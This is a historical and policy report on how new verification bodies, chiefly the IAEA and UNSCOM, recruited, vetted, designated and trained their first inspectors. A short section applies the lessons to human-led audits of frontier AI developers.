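# Recruiting and training the first inspectors of a new verification organization

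## What an inspector corps is and how one is built

An inspectorate, or inspector corps, is the group of people an international organization may send to inspect sites. Their work is verification, which means checking, through inspections and other evidence, whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For example, finding out whether a particular factory still makes a banned weapon requires someone to go there who knows what to look for and has the right to enter, and a new organization starts without any such people.

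Four organizations are the main historical cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, work that it calls "safeguards". The United Nations set up its Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over the same task and also carried out long-term monitoring to make sure that Iraq did not rearm (UNMOVIC, *Basic facts*, 2002). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, monitors the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects the civilian chemical industry. It dates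 from 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April (Leklem, *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*). Entry into force makes a treaty binding and inspections under it lawful.

### What inspectors do on site

The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares nuclear inspection to a bank audit. An inspector first checks a facility's accounts against what the state has reported, then confirms that the material is there by counting and weighing items, reading radiation detectors and sending small samples to a laboratory. Inspectors also use seals and cameras so that nobody can move the material unnoticed between visits.

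At a power reactor, the items may be thousands of spent fuel assemblies in a pool. Inspectors use a special viewing device to look for the blue glow each one gives off. The IAEA says a visit to a power plant takes four to ten hours, while a full stocktaking at a large facility can take ten inspectors up to two weeks. One inspector recalled keeping a radiation detector inside his jacket on a winter visit in Kazakhstan because the cold, at minus 30 degrees, would have cracked its display.

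The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex* sets similar rules for chemical weapons inspectors. They may interview anyone who works at a facility, but a representative of the inspected state sits in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing. Inspectors may read any record they think relevant. They may not operate the plant, and the facility's or the state's own people normally take samples and photographs at the inspectors' request. The team must present preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection and write its final report within ten days. The report may contain only facts that bear on compliance, but inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations.

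Inspectors are nearly always accompanied by representatives of the inspected side. When the IAEA visits a site in the United States, staff from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, attend, and the facility provides escorts. The visit starts with a meeting where the inspectors explain what they want to do, and it typically ends with another meeting. Inspectors also do desk work. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice for a middle professional grade on the UN pay scale, lists duties that include reviewing surveillance data remotely and helping to judge whether everything a state has declared is consistent.

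### Why the staff do not come ready-made

Hardly any employer outside verification uses the mix of skills an inspector needs, so hardly any teaches it. Canada's *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource Requirements* (1988), written for the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty, divides a future inspector's work into 21 activities and lists the skills for each. Checking a plant's reports requires knowing the process and seeing where chemicals might disappear from it. Interviewing requires tact and a knowledge of the country's language. For a material balance, which compares what went into a plant with what came out, the paper calls for an engineer or a mathematician.

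The officials also asked where such inspectors would come from. Most of the suitable experts already had good jobs in the chemical industry or in leading research laboratories, and might not want to leave them for work that could prove "rather repetitive, boring and frustrating". The officials suggested a few ways to attract them, such as letting inspectors continue to publish scientific papers, but the problem has never been fully solved.

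Even recruits with the right career background have much of the job left to learn. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2001), the agency then asked for at least six years of relevant nuclear experience at grade P-3 and ten at P-4, the next grade up. It still put every newcomer through a ten-week introductory course because their backgrounds varied so much. About a quarter of inspectors had a background in nuclear physics or a related science, others were chemists or electrical engineers, and a few came from accounting or economics. A reactor engineer knows the fuel but has probably never audited a state's declaration. After the classroom training, newcomers did a practice inspection at a reactor, with all the paperwork of a real one, and then went on trips with experienced colleagues. The training now lasts about six months, and new inspectors have a mentor for their first year.

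UNMOVIC faced a less willing host, so its organizational plan (United Nations, 2000) combined technical courses on weapons, civilian industry, monitoring methods and safety with what the planners called cultural training. This training covered national sensitivities and how to behave when an encounter turns hostile.

Nationality narrows the choice further. States accept inspectors more readily from a body that does not seem to be controlled by a few rich countries, so these organizations aim for geographical distribution, meaning staff from a wide range of member states. But countries with advanced nuclear industries have more experienced professionals to offer, as the IAEA Bulletin acknowledged. The IAEA has responded by training some of its own future applicants. *Consultant*, an IAEA job notice for the coordinator of its Safeguards Traineeship Programme, states that the programme aims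 to increase the number of qualified candidates from developing countries.

### From mandate to first inspection

Eight steps lie between the decision to inspect and the first visit.

| Step | What happens | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and budget | States grant the right to inspect and the money to pay for it | Agreement among the states |
| Job definition | Planners turn inspection tasks into posts, grades and required skills | A draft of the inspection rules |
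| Search | The organization advertises, or asks governments for names | Job definition, and money for the first salaries |
| Selection | Recruiters compare and interview candidates | Applications |
| Vetting | Checks on competence, loyalties, health and fitness to hold secrets | A shortlist |
| Training | Recruits learn the rules and instruments and practise on a real site | Selected people, a course and instructors |
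| Designation | The organization proposes each inspector to a state, which may refuse | Named inspectors and a legal basis in force |
| Deployment | A team travels with its visas, equipment and instructions | Everything above |

Some of these steps can overlap. Job definition can begin before the organization exists. The Canadian officials worked from a draft treaty, nine years before the real one took effect, and urged states to use the waiting time to assemble and train staff. States set up a Preparatory Commission, which, according to the OPCW, laid the groundwork from 1993 to 1997. When Leklem reported on the first weeks of the treaty, inspectors were already on staff and routine inspections were due to begin in June. The drawback of starting early is that governments have to pay for a corps before it has any right to inspect, and recruits have to prepare for a job whose starting date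 depends on how quickly parliaments ratify the treaty.

Course designers can write the syllabus and look for practice sites while recruiters are still reading applications. Vetting can also overlap with training if the organization accepts that it will train some people it later rejects. The IAEA is more cautious and starts its course only after vetting. It may run background checks on candidates under serious consideration, and it makes appointment conditional on a medical report.

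The IAEA also recruits in batches. A single notice fills several posts, and an earlier vacancy shows that each intake begins with a training programme on a fixed date. The 2025 notice opened on 23 April and closed on 11 June, with training scheduled for March to August 2026. Even with decades of experience, the IAEA needs about sixteen months to get from advertisement to trained inspector. The course takes six of those months, and the other ten are spent advertising the posts, choosing and checking candidates, and waiting for the next intake to start.

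Outsiders tend to miss the designation step. An IAEA document of 1961 explains that designation means assigning inspectors to a task, not recruiting or appointing them. Someone can be employed and fully trained and still have no right to enter a given country. Under the IAEA's model agreement with states, the agency must get the state's consent to each inspector, and the state may withdraw that consent at any time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's governing board.

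Under the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW had 30 days from entry into force to send every member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Each state then had 30 days from acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it and issue visas to the rest. Anyone it did not refuse in that time was considered accepted. If both sides used all the time allowed, the first team could not enter for two months, even if it was ready sooner. A state could also reject an inspector later, on 30 days' notice, but it could not remove anyone from a team after being notified of that team's inspection. A corps therefore needs spare inspectors to replace those whom a particular state refuses.

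Sometimes a new organization has to recruit without knowing when its inspectors will deploy. UNMOVIC received its mandate in December 1999, but the planners could only assume that Iraq would accept it. Hiring a full corps at once would have meant paying inspectors who could not yet deploy. The United Nations plan suggested filling the core posts promptly and leaving full recruitment for later. This kept costs down, but it would leave the commission short of inspectors if Iraq suddenly admitted them.

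### Two measures

The time from mandate to first inspection runs from the decision that orders the inspections to the first team's arrival on site. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, its first chemical weapons inspection began on 9 June 1991, 67 days after the Security Council's resolution of 3 April.

When measuring how long a treaty organization takes to field inspectors, the starting point is debatable, because states sign a treaty long before it binds them. The OPCW took a matter of weeks from its treaty's entry into force, but about four years from the start of its Preparatory Commission. A comparison with UNSCOM has to give both figures, because the first is a fair measure of how ready the inspectors were when the treaty took effect, and the second of how long it took to prepare them.

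Yield is the number of inspectors appointed divided by the number of trainees. If 60 people start a course and the organization appoints 45 of them, the yield is 0.75. At that rate, an organization that wants 90 inspectors must find 120 trainees. Yield differs from the selection rate, which is the share of applicants hired. The IAEA receives around 250 applications a year and hires 15 to 25 people, a selection rate of 6 to 10 per cent, but it does most of its sifting before the course begins. Yield matters most when people train without the promise of a post, as they may have to before a treaty enters into force.

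### Three ways to staff a corps

Under direct employment, the organization hires inspectors itself, usually on fixed-term contracts. The contract in the IAEA's 2025 notice runs for 36 months. The inspectors answer only to the organization, because Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. The risks are that hiring will be slow and that the pay will be too low to draw the best candidates away from their current jobs.

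Secondment is a loan of staff by a government or employer, which usually keeps paying their salaries. UNSCOM got most of its staff this way. Secondment brings in experienced people quickly and cheaply, but they may remain loyal to the lender, or others may suspect that they do. Canada's paper describes a similar problem with borrowing specialists from industry. A company would lend a specialist partly for the knowledge they would bring back, and this raised concerns about confidentiality.

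A roster is a list of trained people who keep their ordinary jobs and whom the organization can call up for inspections. It gives the organization access to specialists who would never leave their careers, but they may be busy or out of practice when called. UNMOVIC's planners wanted everyone on the roster to complete the commission's own training first and to work under a UN contract when called up. They meant the roster to supplement a core of UN employees, and they allowed experts paid by a government only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.

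### Why speed matters for AI

A nuclear inspector's training stays useful for a long time because a fuel pool changes little from year to year, whereas AI models change within months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists human-led audits as one of four ways to check on AI developers, and the auditors will have to keep up with the systems they audit. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of AI models into a single index, has found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The IAEA allows sixteen months between advertising a post and finishing the training course. At the current rate, the best score would rise by nearly 19 points in that time, almost twice the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025. Inspectors recruited on that timetable could arrive at a frontier lab, a company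 that develops the most capable models, to examine systems that did not exist when they applied.

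## The IAEA, 1957 to 1980: settling who could be an inspector

The IAEA now takes about sixteen months to get from a job advertisement to a trained inspector. Its first inspection came more than four years after the agency began work in 1957. The agency's statute provided for inspectors, but its member states had not agreed on who they should be. They settled the question in June 1961, and the first inspection followed in February 1962. Until then, the agency employed a handful of people to write rules for future inspections.

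David Fischer helped negotiate the statute and then worked at the agency for more than twenty years. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) he traces the slow start to a disagreement between the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries over how far inspection should reach. The commission that planned the agency could not forecast how much inspecting there would be, so it barely mentioned the subject. In June 1958 India, with Soviet backing, asked the agency's Board of Governors to postpone setting up a safeguards division. The Board rejected the proposal 17 to 6. A month later Sterling Cole, the first Director General, appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's director and first member.

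### Five people on the fifth floor

By 1959 the division had grown to five professionals and two secretaries, according to *IAEA safeguards* (1987) by Grümm, who had run the agency's safeguards department. The division had no separate budget and no facilities to inspect.

Carlos Büchler, an Argentine telecommunications engineer, joined them that July on a two-year contract. He had studied nuclear engineering in Norway and the United States and spent three years working on research and training reactors at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Safeguards work was mostly keeping track of nuclear material, and he worried that he had never done it until he discovered that only one of the five professionals had. "We were, therefore, true amateurs," he wrote in his memoir, which appears in the IAEA's collection of personal reflections, *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). A senior colleague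 once told a staff meeting that an implosion bomb could not work because metals do not compress, although one had destroyed much of Nagasaki fourteen years earlier.

The division's offices were on the fifth floor of a former hotel whose lift stopped at the fourth. Colleagues who ran technical assistance for developing countries thought the safeguards staff were delaying the agency's real work. Some of the division's staff went home or moved to other departments. Büchler stayed because the Board approved the first safeguards rules in January 1961 and he guessed inspections would follow.

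Davenport (2022), in *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, dates the hiring of the first inspector to two years after the agency's founding, which fits Büchler's arrival. But Büchler was not strictly an inspector yet, because the Board had not decided who could be one. A paper the IAEA prepared for its 1959 General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, already listed an Inspector General's office and a Division of Inspection, but nobody had settled how to fill them.

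### Two proposals and a compromise

In 1960 the Board agreed on how inspectors should behave, but not on where they should come from. *The Agency's Inspectors* (IAEA, 1960), a memorandum from the Board to the General Conference, sets out the two main proposals. The first was that only regular officials of the agency should serve as inspectors.

Under the second proposal, the Director General would select the inspectors and the Board would approve them. They would come from a broad range of member states, including both suppliers and recipients of nuclear material or equipment. A country being inspected could ask for an inspector of its choice to join the team, and so could any country that had made nuclear material or special equipment available to the agency. The agency would have to agree.

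The memorandum does not give the arguments on either side, but the second proposal had obvious appeal. A supplier could check for itself that its uranium was not going into bombs, and a government nervous about foreigners in its laboratories would have one of its own people on the team. But an inspector named by the inspected state would presumably help to write the findings, whereas an escort just watches the team at work. The agency would also have had to make room on each trip for people it had neither chosen nor trained.

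Governors also disagreed about how to apply geographical distribution to inspectors. The Board postponed the whole subject "until a more appropriate time" and told the General Conference that it would not consider its work on the inspectorate complete until it had resolved these issues.

The Board returned to the two proposals in April and June 1961 and reached a decision on 29 June. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Director General would appoint the Inspector General and every professional officer in the Division of Inspection as agency staff, but only after sending the Board the applications he recommended and getting its approval. This combined the first proposal, to make inspectors regular officials, with the second, to give the Board a say over each of them. The Board dropped the clause that would have let interested countries add their own inspectors.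 Fischer explains that the decision also ruled out national officials on temporary loan, so the IAEA had rejected secondment for its inspectors before it carried out any inspections.

Fischer reported in 1997 that the Board had approved every candidate the Director General proposed, although governors often complained that too few inspectors came from developing countries. The need for approval may still have influenced who got the job, since a Director General who has to defend each candidate in front of rival governments has a reason to leave out the controversial ones.

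### How designation works

Even with the Board's approval, an inspector could not enter a country without being designated for it. The 1961 decision brought into effect the designation rules that the Board had drafted a year earlier. They were a guide for negotiators and bound a state only once it had signed an agreement that included them.

The Director General writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and a written certification of the person's qualifications. The state may ask for further consultations, and has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector. If it does, the Director General may designate the inspector for that state, and the state must issue any visa as quickly as possible.

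If a state objects to an inspector, either when the inspector is proposed or later, the Director General has to propose someone else. He can choose whether to take repeated refusals to the Board.

These rules gave reluctant states more room to delay than the chemical weapons treaty does, because the IAEA needed the state to accept each inspector explicitly, whereas the treaty counts silence as acceptance. A government could take 30 days to reject one candidate and another 30 to accept the next, delaying an inspector by two months without breaking any rule. Once a state had accepted an inspector, the agency still had to give at least a week's notice of each visit, including the inspectors' names, although 24 hours could be enough for a special inspection after an incident. Designation covers one state at a time, so ten inspectors who all need to be able to work in eight countries require 80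 separate acceptances.

Governments wanted this control because international inspection alarmed them. Fischer describes many as shocked that foreigners working for an international agency would enter their most advanced research and industrial sites, and they worried about industrial and military espionage. Their unease was greater because the nuclear powers, the European Community and the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe would be exempt. In the mid-1960s, when the United States began to insist that the IAEA take over inspections that American officials had been doing under bilateral agreements, every partner except Japan objected strenuously at first, because they were on friendly terms with the Americans, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. The right to refuse individual inspectors gave them some protection against that risk.

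### Learning the job in Norway and the United States

The first inspection took place in February 1962, eight months after the Board's decision. It was of NORA, a Norwegian research reactor that ran at almost no power and had come under safeguards because the agency supplied its fuel. Norway asked for an exemption, which the rules allowed for reactors of less than 3 megawatts, and the agency agreed on condition that it could verify the design first. Büchler and the division's director carried out the inspection "very carefully", though there was little to inspect, and sent the Director General what Büchler calls a rather solemn cable confirming what was already obvious. The Board then approved the exemption, and NORA was not inspected again. Japan had already obtained an exemption for uranium that the agency had supplied to one of its reactors, so the inspectors lost another chance to practise.

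The United States agreed to open four of its reactors to the inspectors, mainly as a training exercise. These were the first significant facilities the agency inspected. For publicity, the first inspection began on 1 June 1962, the day the agreement took effect. It lasted two weeks. The team consisted of Büchler and a consultant who was not on the agency's staff. The consultant could not become a designated inspector, because the Board had decided less than a year earlier that all inspectors must be agency officials. Büchler attributes the team's makeup to "a complicated set of circumstances" and admits to misgivings about it.

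The agreement also brought regular contact with the safeguards staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who were then the only people with extensive experience of such inspections. The IAEA's staff learned from them how to account for nuclear material, audit a facility's records and take a physical inventory. Büchler considered their help essential, and 35 years later he wrote that the agency was still using the methods it had developed from it. A later agreement with Britain let inspectors train at the Bradwell nuclear power station.

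For most of the 1960s, new inspectors learned mainly on the job and from people who had done similar work for a government. In 1967, ten of them took part in an exercise at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, where they followed ten tons of used reactor fuel through the process and tested their procedures for accounting for all of it. Less than 0.3 per cent of the material remained unaccounted for. According to Fischer, the agency held its first training course for inspectors in 1969, seven years after the visit to Norway.

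A permanent training unit followed in February 1980. Pontes, Bates and Dixon describe its programme in *Training of the Agency's inspectors* (1981). Recruits spent a week reading and then eight weeks on an introductory course, after which they could inspect fairly simple facilities, such as power reactors. After a few real inspections, they returned for two more weeks on auditing, sampling and plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. The unit also ran one-week courses on the agency's database and on measuring instruments, and later ones on fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. More specialized courses came in the second year.

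The unit still depended heavily on governments. The Soviet Union and East Germany hosted practice inspections for new inspectors, and the United States taught them measurement techniques at Los Alamos. Britain and Canada ran courses for experienced inspectors. The host government usually paid for everything, including air fares. Pontes and colleagues say that the safeguards department lacked the resources to provide this training itself. They also mention a chronic shortage of instructors and equipment, which was one reason the unit recorded lessons on video.

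### The size of the corps

The first count of the whole corps dates from 1970, when there were 40 inspectors. In the table, the figures for 1959, 1970, 1980 and 1986 come from Grümm. Those for 1981 come from a minister's answer to the British Parliament, in Hansard's *International Atomic Energy Authority*, and those for 2000 come from the IAEA Bulletin. "Sites" is the total of major facilities and minor locations.

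| Year | Safeguards staff | Inspectors | Sites under safeguards | Sites per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1970 | 70 | 40 | about 162 | 4.1 |
| 1980 | 270 | 120 | 717 | 6.0 |
| 1981 | – | 133 | 789 | 5.9 |
| 1986 | about 440 | 190 | 899 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | just over 600 | 213 designated | about 900 | 4.2 |

The last column is only a rough guide to workload, because a reprocessing plant takes far more effort to inspect than a small research reactor. Research reactors made up most of the major facilities in 1970.

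### Why the corps grew slowly

During the IAEA's first four years, the obstacles to fielding inspectors were almost entirely political. The agency could not field any until the Board decided who could be an inspector, however many good candidates it found.

Politics also limited the number of places to inspect. In 1958 the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear organization, check the use of American nuclear supplies in its member countries. Cole protested by telegram to President Eisenhower, without success. The agreement kept the IAEA's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also gave the Soviet Union a reason to side with the critics of inspection, since the IAEA would have no oversight of West Germany, the country whose nuclear industry most worried Moscow.

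American policy was still unsettled in August 1962, when Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held the hearing *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that many countries preferred to deal with Washington directly. Henry Smyth, the US representative to the IAEA, told the committee that he had never really understood the objection to inspection, because the operators of a well-run nuclear plant ought to want outsiders to look over their records from time to time. He concluded that the only real objection was "a psychological and political one".

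The politics changed in June 1963, when the Soviet Union surprised the Board by voting for wider safeguards. That September, a single agreement with Japan and the United States covered 13 reactors and critical facilities. By the end of 1963 the agency was responsible for some 24 installations, up from none two years earlier, and by June 1970 it had agreements covering 82.

The corps seems to have kept up with this growth. In 1970 its 40 inspectors carried out 172 inspections, or about four each, compared with almost eleven each in 1986. Grümm notes that the department was also negotiating the detailed arrangements for each facility and still working out its methods, so the inspectors of 1970 had plenty of other work. Still, four inspections a year does not suggest that a shortage of inspectors was delaying visits.

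Money was tight in the early years, but it does not seem to have been the main limit before 1980. The IAEA's budget proposal for 1964 cut eight professional posts across the agency. After that, according to Fischer, safeguards spending grew faster than the number of facilities, from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970. By 1980 it had reached $18 million, fourteen times the 1970 figure, while the number of inspectors had tripled. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and some of the money went on instruments, computers and a laboratory. The budget became a real constraint only in the 1980s, when Grümm recalls that restrictions kept the department from reaching the size it thought necessary.

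The best evidence of a staff shortage comes from the late 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required member states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. *Field experience of safeguards inspectors* (1981) reports that the agency's workload then "increased greatly". It rose most after EURATOM's members and Japan joined the treaty in 1975 and 1976. Between 1970 and 1980 the number of sites more than quadrupled while the number of inspectors only tripled, so each inspector had six sites instead of four. Grümm confirms that for a while the agency could not recruit and train staff fast enough.

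It is harder to say whether good candidates were scarce or the agency was slow to hire and train them. Experienced people were rare from the start, as Büchler found in 1959, but that hardly mattered while there was nothing to inspect. Twenty years later, in *International Safeguards Inspector*, Büchler (1979) asked whether the job was "a profession with a future" and examined whether the pay, contracts and career prospects were good enough to attract qualified people. This suggests he saw recruitment as a problem. Without figures for vacancies and applicants, though, the case for scarce candidates remains weaker than the case for slow hiring and training.

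### The corps at the end of 2000

By the end of 2000 the IAEA had a corps of inspectors that a new organization might take as its model. About half of the roughly 600 people in its safeguards department were approved to act as inspectors, and 213 of those were designated. Some of the others may have been managers, or waiting for states to respond. The designated inspectors carried out nearly 2,500 inspections that year, about twelve each. The inspectorate included 69 nationalities, and 38 per cent of the inspectors in the divisions that carry out inspections came from developing countries, which partly met the governors' old complaint.

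The agency preferred recruits who had helped run nuclear facilities. They took a ten-week introductory course and did a practice inspection at a reactor, then returned within a year or two for courses on measurement and on more complicated plants. In 1991, Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the agency's weakness in detecting activities that a state has not declared, and the agency added training in how to spot them.

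Initial training has since grown from ten weeks to about six months, and the agency hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year. At that rate, a new organization would need eight and a half to fourteen years to recruit 213 inspectors, even if none left.

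## UNSCOM, 1991: inspectors lent by governments

In 1991 UNSCOM relied almost entirely on inspectors lent by governments, a practice the IAEA had decided against in 1961. UNSCOM's first team was in Iraq within ten weeks.

Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 created UNSCOM and left Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNSCOM's fields were chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. No international body was running inspections in those fields at the time, and diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. The starting dates below come from a British minister's list of the first 20 inspections, given to Parliament and printed in Hansard (1991).

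| Field | Responsible body | First inspection began | Days after the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | 14 May | 41 |
| Chemical | UNSCOM | 9 June | 67 |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | 30 June | 88 |
| Biological | UNSCOM | 2 August | 121 |

### The IAEA's head start

The IAEA could go first because it already had inspectors. On 15 April its Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team of four professionals and two clerical staff. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), this group put together an inspection team of 35 in four weeks. Some members came from the agency's safeguards department. Governments lent experts in uranium enrichment and weapons technology, and other specialists joined to deal with unexploded bombs, unsafe buildings and radiation. The UN sent armed guards from New York. Everyone met in Vienna on 13 May for a briefing and flew to Baghdad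 early the next morning.

The IAEA also borrowed people, despite its 1961 decision. Presumably it could do so because this team worked under a Security Council resolution rather than an ordinary safeguards agreement. But the IAEA's own inspectors had all worked together before, and Thorne thinks this explains much of its lead. UNSCOM's chemical and missile teams had no such organization behind them and took longer to train and organize. UNSCOM sent two of its people on the IAEA's first trip to observe.

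### A dozen people in New York

One of the two was Derek Boothby, a former Royal Navy officer who worked in the UN's disarmament department. In Boothby and Krasno (1998), an oral history interview, he recalls reading a draft of the resolution in March and realizing that the UN had no organization in place for the work it was about to take on. Colleagues told him the headquarters building had no free offices. He found some on the thirtieth floor that looked empty and moved his own office there without permission, because that was how to get an engineer to connect the telephones.

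He then had to find out what sort of contract an inspector should have, and whether the UN would be liable if one were injured or killed. Every inspector also needed UN identity papers. Bomb disposal was the hardest post to fill. Boothby asked the British, the Americans and the French, but all of them refused to send soldiers to Baghdad so soon after the war, so he hired an American company. On the day its staff were due to leave, the company's insurer demanded another $50,000, which UNSCOM paid. Governments soon became more willing, and by September Canada, New Zealand, Britain and Germany had lent bomb disposal teams.

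UNSCOM's headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts in its first months, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), an account of the inspections compiled by its successor, UNMOVIC. They worked under 21 commissioners, who were diplomats and arms control experts. Some commissioners also went on inspections. The headquarters staff studied Iraq's declarations, planned the visits and asked governments for people. A dozen was enough because almost everyone else joined for a single trip.

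UNSCOM also avoided the delays of designation, because an exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq, in force from 14 May, let inspectors enter the country without restriction.

### A small club of experts

UNSCOM's executive chairman, Rolf Ekéus, was a Swedish diplomat who had chaired the negotiations on the chemical weapons treaty. There he had met the delegations' technical advisers, many of whom came from national defence laboratories. In Ekéus and Krasno (1998), an interview in the same series as Boothby's, he calls the world's chemical weapons experts "a small club" and says he knew practically all of them, including their personal characteristics. Years of meetings in Geneva had in effect replaced the search and selection that take the IAEA months, so he could recruit without advertising or interviewing.

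This worked less well outside Ekéus's own field. Few countries had biological weapons experts, and some that did may have kept quiet to protect secret programmes. Six or seven countries supplied nearly all the biological experts UNSCOM used. Ekéus could use an expert a couple of times, but replacing one who left was difficult. For expertise in nuclear weapons design, he depended on four of the five recognized nuclear powers. He also jokingly asked states widely suspected of having nuclear weapons, and they replied that they had no such experts.

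Missile experts came mainly from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Germany had inherited Scud missiles, the basis of Iraq's arsenal, from the East German army. China declined to help. Ekéus thought this was because experts who work together every day may keep their countries' secrets for a month or two but then start sharing them.

A British minister told Parliament in October 1991 that UNSCOM's executive chairman chose the inspectors mainly for their professional expertise, though he also wanted as many countries represented as practicable (Hansard, 1991). Britain supplied people for 17 of the first 20 inspections, including those led by the IAEA.

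Borrowing inspectors suited the job people expected, which seemed too short to justify a permanent staff. Ekéus thought Iraq would cooperate and that his inspectors would mostly check its declarations. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the last chapter of the Compendium, says many inspectors and Council members thought the work might take no more than a year.

### The Special Service Agreement

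Most of the experts worked under a Special Service Agreement, a type of UN contract that did not make them UN staff. Their governments continued to pay their salaries, while UNSCOM paid for travel and a daily allowance. Legally, the inspectors were "experts on mission" for the UN, which gave them certain privileges and immunities.

The arrangement let UNSCOM take on experts without waiting for the UN to create and fund posts, and the experts did not have to resign from their jobs. UNSCOM had little choice. In October 1991 Ekéus reported that it still had no approved budget and could offer its personnel only short-term posts.

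Sometimes a government had to find someone outside its own staff. Ewen Buchanan told a United Nations oral history interviewer that UNSCOM had asked the British Foreign Office for someone to replace Tim Trevan, UNSCOM's spokesman. Buchanan had already left the Foreign Office, but a former colleague offered him the job and said the British would pay him.

A US Air Force record released by the US Department of Defense (1997) describes a more typical loan. On 31 July 1991 a bomb disposal unit in the Gulf learned that UNSCOM wanted four people for three inspections starting in September. The Air Force chose four, with six alternates. All of them needed a full medical examination and vaccinations against plague, cholera and anthrax, and had to fill in forms for a UN certificate. A month later three of the four were in Bahrain, where UNSCOM had its field office. The fourth had dropped out for medical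 reasons, and the team's leader replaced him with a British technician instead of one of the alternates, because the technician had already been on an inspection and had his certificate.

### One team, September 1991

The three Americans joined UNSCOM 13, the fourth missile inspection. The US Department of Defense record lists the whole team, which had 16 members of nine nationalities:

| Role | Members |
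|---|---|
| Team leader | 1 American |
| Missile experts | 2 Americans, 2 Soviets, 1 French, 1 German, 1 Italian |
| Bomb disposal | 3 Americans, 1 Briton |
| Medical | a doctor and a medic, both from New Zealand |
| Photographer | 1 Swede |
| Translator | 1 Palestinian |

This team had an Italian missile expert, although Ekéus later said that even a country as advanced as Italy had none to offer. His general point that few countries had such experts still holds, since the team's other six missile experts came from four major powers. Six of the team's 16 members were American.

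They gathered in a Holiday Inn. On 2 September they received medical and financial briefings, along with UN hats and armbands. The next day a multinational group showed them maps, drawings and photographs of the places they would inspect. Most of the briefers were American, and the Air Force writer remarks, "I will not speculate as to their employer." The team had the rest of the time for personal business and getting used to the heat.

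The team was then delayed by a day because UN certificates for five of the Americans had not arrived, and the State Department would not let them travel without the legal protection the certificates gave. The certificates came on the evening of 5 September, and the team flew to Iraq the next morning. They were told to say only that they were from the UN, but this fooled few people. Iraqis in the market sometimes took them for Canadians or New Zealanders, but several said they knew the visitors were American, and that they liked them.

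### How much training they had

UNMOVIC's Compendium gives two different accounts of the training. According to chapter I, inspectors normally trained in Bahrain for a few days to a week before an inspection, depending on its nature. According to chapter VIII, chief inspectors had three days of training, and the others had none and learned on the job.

The two accounts may describe the same few days. Ekéus remembered team leaders briefing and training their people in Bahrain and testing gas masks, protective suits and detectors with them. The Air Force record mentions several briefings for UNSCOM 13 but no course. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a stay counted as training. A chemical team that had to work in protective suits probably needed more practice than one looking for missiles.

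By either account, UNSCOM taught its inspectors very little compared with the ten-week course the IAEA later gave its recruits, and depended on what they had learned at home. The Air Force technicians, for example, already knew how to recognize and avoid unexploded bombs, and they kept training at their base in Saudi Arabia until they left for Bahrain. But the inspectors could not have learned at home how to inspect a country that was hiding things. The first teams worked out detailed procedures as they went, and later teams used these as templates.

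Choosing the wrong specialists could also spoil an inspection. One inspector told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, about a site that Iraq said made single-cell protein, a kind of animal feed. The team had not brought any experts in making it, who "would have seen in five minutes" that the plant was not set up for that purpose.

### What borrowing cost

UNSCOM had trouble keeping people. From 1991 to 1993, staff lent to its headquarters stayed for between a few months and a year. Inspection teams usually spent one or two weeks in Iraq, and most inspectors took part in only one or two inspections. UNSCOM wanted its best people back for follow-up visits, and a small core returned repeatedly, but only people who were free and whose governments would release them again could come.

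As a result, UNSCOM kept losing what its inspectors had learned. New inspectors spent much of their time learning about particular sites and the Iraqis who worked there. This mattered more once it became clear that Iraq's declarations were false. To notice that an official had changed his story, someone had to remember the earlier version. By 1993 UNSCOM had recognized that it needed people to stay longer.

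At first many governments sent their best experts, but UNMOVIC reports that they tended to offer less experienced people as time went on. The Compendium does not explain why, but an employer can probably spare its best chemist more readily for a few weeks in an emergency than year after year. Some skills were scarce from the start. Very few people anywhere had worked on the bulk production of chemical or biological weapons, and UNSCOM also struggled to find munitions specialists, missile engineers and experts on fermenters, the vessels used to grow microbes.

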